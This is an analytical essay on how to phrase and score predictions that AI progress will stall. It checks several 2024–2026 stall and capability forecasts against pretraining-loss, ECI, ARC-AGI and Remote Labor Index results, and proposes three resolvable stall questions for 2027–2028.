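Ana understood the situation and Ben had it backwards, but they get the same score on the single question. Separate questions would give Ana a better expected score. If Ana's probabilities are right, the expected average is 0.125 on the two questions and about 0.25 on the single one, because the single forecast also has to account for which meaning the judge will choose.

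### What a precise question can miss

A forecaster can win a precise bet and still be wrong about what they cared about. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, a forum user, Remmelt, stood to win $25,000 if AI crashed by the end of 2026 and to lose $5,000 if it didn't. A crash required at least two of three things: yearly revenue below $1.6 billion at OpenAI, yearly revenue below $400 million at Anthropic, or data-centre revenue below $8.5 billion in any quarter at the chipmaker Nvidia. Remmelt had first suggested measures of investment, but the other bettor wanted to exclude falls caused by interest rates or tariffs. Remmelt conceded that the final criteria were "rather indirect for capturing my view". By the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together were earning at a rate of $30.4 billion a year, so investment could have collapsed without bringing revenue near the bet's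 thresholds.

The ECI has a similar limitation. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. The ECI could rise by 28 points in two years and employers could still have no system that can take over a job.

Metaculus suggests covering a broad subject with several specific questions. A forecaster could therefore add a third question to the pair on loss and the ECI, about whether any system will meet Epoch AI's employee standard by the end of 2028. This is closer to what an employer wants to know, but it covers one organisation's work and depends more on its staff's judgement. It also can't replace a question about the rate of progress, because the answer could remain no through two years of rapid improvement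 if models started far below the standard.

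## Stall predictions scored against the record

A forecaster who read the reports about Orion in November 2024 could have turned "AI has hit a wall" into at least five predictions for the year from 30 November 2024 to 30 November 2025:

- A: AI has hit a wall.
- B: OpenAI's pretraining loss will fall by less than 0.03.
- C: The best ECI score will rise by less than 8 points.
- D: The best score on ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the ARC-AGI puzzles, at a cost of $1 a puzzle or less will not rise.
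- E: If B comes true, so will C.

| Version | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | Depends on what "wall" means | Cannot be settled |
| B | The lowest loss fell by 0.028 | True, barely |
| C | The record rose by 16.4 points | False |
| D | The best score for $1 rose to at least 72.8% | False |
| E | B came true and C did not | False |

### How each verdict comes out

By November 2024, the lowest loss of any OpenAI model released was GPT-4o's 0.904. GPT-4.5 lowered it to 0.876 in February 2025, and no OpenAI release went lower that year. The loss therefore fell by 0.028, which makes B true by a margin of 0.002. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham's fitted trend line falls by 0.022, which also makes B true.

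But a forecaster who started from GPT-4's loss of about 0.91 would calculate a fall of 0.034, and B would be false. The result also depends on the unit of loss, since a fall of 0.028 in natural logarithms is a fall of 0.040 in bits. It's also unclear whether the prediction covers unreleased models. GPT-4.5 probably existed in November 2024, under the name Orion, so its improvement might belong to the year before.

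Nobody outside OpenAI could have settled B at the end of 2025. The company did not publish its losses until 22 November 2026, so a judge would have had to void the question or rely on leaks. Pachocki writes that publishing the losses "took some consideration", because they show competitors where OpenAI stands. A good question about one axis therefore needs a measurement that somebody already publishes and is likely to keep publishing.

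B also doesn't show why the loss fell so little. If gw is right that OpenAI spent those two years failing to scale up pretraining, B came true because runs went badly or never happened, and the returns to a successful run could have been as good as before.

C is much easier to settle because it was wrong by a wide margin. In Epoch AI's list of record-setting models, o1-mini held the record at 136.64 when the year began, and Gemini 3 Pro raised it to 153.06 on 18 November 2025. The rise of 16.42 points is about twice the threshold. If the year had ended on 15 November, when GPT-5 Pro held the record at 150.29, the rise would have been 13.65 points, still well above the threshold. An older edition of Epoch AI's index gives a rise of 17.56 points, from 136.43 for o1-mini to 153.99 for Gemini 3 Pro.

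D is false, even without knowing the best score for $1 in November 2024. GPT-5.1, released on 13 November 2025, scored 72.8% at about $0.67 a puzzle. No system had scored that high at any price before OpenAI announced an early version of o3 in December 2024, so the best score for $1 must have risen. That version of o3 scored 75.7%, and estimates of its cost in the cheaper setting range from $27 to $200 a puzzle. The price of a score in the seventies therefore fell by a factor of about 40 to 300 within a year, depending on the estimate. A forecaster who had named GPQA Diamond, where the best score under a fixed price limit levelled off, would have had a better chance of being right.

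E is false because its condition was met and its prediction failed. B covers one company and C covers all of them, so if Google had set every record while OpenAI made no progress, E would have compared one company's pretraining with another company's product. That mismatch doesn't change the result here, because OpenAI's own best score rose by 13.65 points over the year.

### The same predictions in other years

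The verdicts change if the forecaster starts earlier or waits longer. The table keeps the same yearly thresholds, so the two-year window allows a fall of 0.06 in loss and a rise of 16 points on the ECI.

| Window | Fall in loss | B | Rise in best ECI score | C | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 0.02 or less | True | 0.3 | True | True |
| November 2024 to November 2025 | 0.028 | True | 16.4 | False | False |
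| November 2025 to November 2026 | 0.12 to 0.14 | False | about 21 | False | Void |
| November 2024 to November 2026 | 0.14 to 0.17 | False | about 37 | False | Void |

The METR trend gives the lower figure for the fall in loss over the year to November 2026: about three months at 0.022 a year and nine months at 0.156 a year, or 0.12 in total. The higher figure is 0.144, the drop from GPT-4.5's 0.876 to the 0.732 of OpenAI's unreleased model. Both are at least four times the threshold. Anyone who predicted in November 2024 that pretraining would stall for one year was right, but a prediction of two years was wrong.

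C stays false however one extends it. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 comes from a later edition of the index than Gemini 3 Pro's 153.06, but editions differ by only a few points, too few to explain a rise of about 21. The trend in Epoch AI's September data gave 168.0 for mid-November 2026, with a 90% interval from 164.5 to 174.1, so the score is also at the very top of the expected range.

The first row shows a real one-year stall in AI on this measure. GPT-4 set the record at 126.19 on 14 March 2023, and a year later Claude 3 Opus held it at 126.51. The individual scores are uncertain by several points, but the rise was almost certainly below 8. Someone who wrote B, C and E the day after GPT-4's release would have been right about all three. Over the next twelve months the record rose by 16 points, and the stall ended with the largest change of method in the period.

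Both measures could have stayed flat in that first year because developers were busy with cheaper models or because the next big idea wasn't ready, so the year doesn't prove that pretraining holds back everything else. Of the later windows, one was a clear counterexample to E and the others could not be used to test it.

### Predictions that people really made

In May 2026 METR published a time horizon of about 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and some people on social media panicked. Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that METR's headline figure requires success only half the time and covers only software tasks. His "strong intuition" was that Mythos would score "under 20% and perhaps under 10%" on the Remote Labor Index.

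The index is a good choice for a sceptic. Signal/Noise's *Paid on Acceptance* describes it as 240 real freelance projects that clients had paid people about $140,000 to complete. Graders judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. The best model completed 2.5% of the projects when the index launched in October 2025.

Marcus did not give a version number, but in May he must have meant Claude Mythos Preview. There seems to be no published score for that model, so the prediction remains unresolved. Claude Fable 5, a later model, provides the nearest figure, having taken first place on the leaderboard with 16.1%. Marcus was therefore probably right about 20%, but 10% remains open. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2. If "Mythos" meant the newest model of that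 name, Marcus would be wrong on both numbers, but that model did not exist when he made the prediction.

In the same essay, Marcus said he was absolutely sure that time horizons would not keep doubling until they reached 580 times the age of the universe, a figure somebody had joked about. He compared the idea to expecting a baby that has doubled in weight to keep doubling until college. His prediction is certain to come true, but it has no date, so it gives no reason to expect a slowdown in 2027 rather than 2047. A forecast about the ECI would not have separated him from the optimists at the time either. Marcus cited a chart on which Mythos was not far off the ECI trend, and Todd, who is much more bullish, also reported that outsiders thought it was on trend.

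Some optimistic forecasts have also been wrong. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published in April 2025, forecast that AI agents would score 85% on the coding test SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), published that August, reports 74.9%, about ten points below the forecast.

Forecasters with strong records erred in the other direction, underestimating progress. According to gentic.news, which relays a post by the business professor Ethan Mollick, superforecasters predicted in early May 2026 that the longest task AI could complete 80% of the time would reach three to four hours by the end of the year. Mythos reached that range in late May. Marcus had written that METR's 80% chart looked less ominous than its 50% chart, but progress on the 80% chart was still faster than the superforecasters predicted. The two-part S-curve forecast, which predicted that time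 horizons would start heading for a plateau in July 2026, also underestimated progress.

The widest review so far is *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, in which the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in October 2026. Superforecasters and the public had missed by the most. AI experts did better but were still too slow, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Two of the examples show the size of the errors:

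| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters on the combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| Todd on the best FrontierMath score | 32% | 94% by September |

Todd was more bullish than most people but still expected models to score only about a third of what they did. This is strong evidence against predictions of an overall plateau for 2025 or 2026.

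Todd's review is weaker evidence about forecasting skill than the number of misses suggests, because the misses are not independent. If AI improves faster than people expect, forecasts about mathematics, revenue and time horizons will all be too low. A person who always guesses high would have done well over these 18 months but badly in the year after GPT-4. The review also can't include sceptics who never gave a number. And high revenue or a high mathematics score doesn't show whether pretraining stalled, so a person who predicted only a pretraining stall could accept all of Todd's results.

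### Thresholds chosen after the fact

The five versions at the start have an unfair advantage over Marcus's prediction because their thresholds come from 2026. B would change from true to false if its threshold were 0.02 instead of 0.03, and C would change from false to true if its threshold were 17 instead of 8. With both changes, the same history would show that pretraining kept going and AI as a whole hit a wall.

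The ECI did not exist in November 2024, and OpenAI's losses are measured on what overfeed.news quotes as the company's "current" main test set, which may also be newer than the question. Someone writing today can also choose a measure that suits their argument, such as WeirdML, the only one on which Epoch AI found no acceleration.

One partial remedy is to replace a hand-picked number with a rule that uses only earlier data. The previous rule of thumb, a quarter of the recent pace, gives quite different thresholds here:

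1. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to o1-mini in September 2024, the best ECI score rose by 10.45 points in 18 months, or 7 points a year. A quarter of that is a little under 2 points.
2. From GPT-3.5 in 2022 to November 2024, OpenAI's lowest loss fell from 0.99 to 0.904, or roughly 0.03 to 0.04 a year. A quarter of that is about 0.01.

The thresholds of 8 points and 0.03 were therefore close to the ordinary pace of the time and would have been odd definitions of a wall. Under the stricter rule, C is still false, B becomes false because the lowest loss fell by 0.028, and E becomes void. B holds only if one compares each year's newest models instead of the best ones, because Mowshowitz considers GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, barely different from GPT-4.

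C's failure doesn't depend much on hindsight. In Epoch AI's data, the record rose by more than 11 points in every one-year window that began after o1-mini's release and ended by September 2026. B's success depends heavily on hindsight, so a claim that OpenAI's pretraining "hit a wall" in 2025 should state the definition it uses.

### Three stall predictions for 2027 and 2028

These predictions don't include probabilities, so each forecaster should add them before the window opens. For all three, the forecaster names in advance a judge with no stake in the result, and the judge decides within nine months of the closing date.

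The first concerns pretraining:

> Between 31 December 2026 and 31 December 2027, the lowest pretraining loss that OpenAI has published on its November 2026 test set will fall by less than 0.04. Unreleased models count from the date OpenAI's chart gives them. Pretraining means any training to predict the next token of existing text, whatever the company calls it. The prediction is void if OpenAI publishes no new losses on that test set by 30 June 2028, or if it announces that it is holding back pretraining under an agreed limit.

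The threshold of 0.04 is about a quarter of the 2026 pace of 0.156 a year. The clause about limits matters because the loss, now 0.732, is already close to the range of 0.68 to 0.70 where Pachocki expects "transformative capabilities". A fall of 0.04 would bring it to 0.692, inside that range. If developers agreed to stop at 0.70, the loss could fall by only 0.032, and the prediction would come true because of the agreement.

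Lorica notes that loss has held up well as a measure while many benchmarks have become obsolete, so saturation is unlikely to make this question unresolvable. Secrecy easily could, because laboratories rarely share such data, according to Kaplan. However, Anthropic's curve is now public too, and a forecaster could ask the same question about it. The threshold for that version should be a quarter of Anthropic's own recent pace, because its units differ from OpenAI's.

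The second prediction concerns overall capability:

> Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2028, there will be 270 consecutive days in which no newly released system beats the existing record on Epoch AI's general ECI by at least one point. Any system the public can buy or download counts, regardless of cost. The judge will use the edition of the index current on 30 June 2029. The prediction is void if Epoch AI has dropped the index without a successor, has warned that it no longer separates the best models, or has not scored the flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

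How long a record stands depends less on the shape of the scale than the measured rate of progress does. The one-point margin keeps a difference well within the index's error from ending a stall. By this rule, GPT-4's record stood for 392 days, until a new version of GPT-4 Turbo beat it in April 2024. As of September 2026, no later record had stood for even five months. A 270-day stall would therefore be a clear break with recent history, though a stall that long has happened before.

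The third prediction concerns paid work:

> Between 31 December 2026 and 31 December 2027, the best score on the Center for AI Safety's public leaderboard for the Remote Labor Index will rise by less than 9 percentage points. Any AI system on the leaderboard counts, with any tools the rules allow and at any cost. The prediction is void if the projects or the grading standard change and nobody rescores the old record, if the best score at the start is above 85%, or if the leaderboard adds no new systems in 2027.

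From October 2025 to November 2026 the best reported score rose from 2.5% to 41.3%, or roughly 36 points a year, and a quarter of that is 9 points. A version with a spending limit would be even more useful to employers. People earned an average of about $583 for each of the 240 projects, so a natural limit would be $58 per project, a tenth of the human price. But unless the leaderboard published what each system spent, this version would be impossible to score, as B was in 2025.
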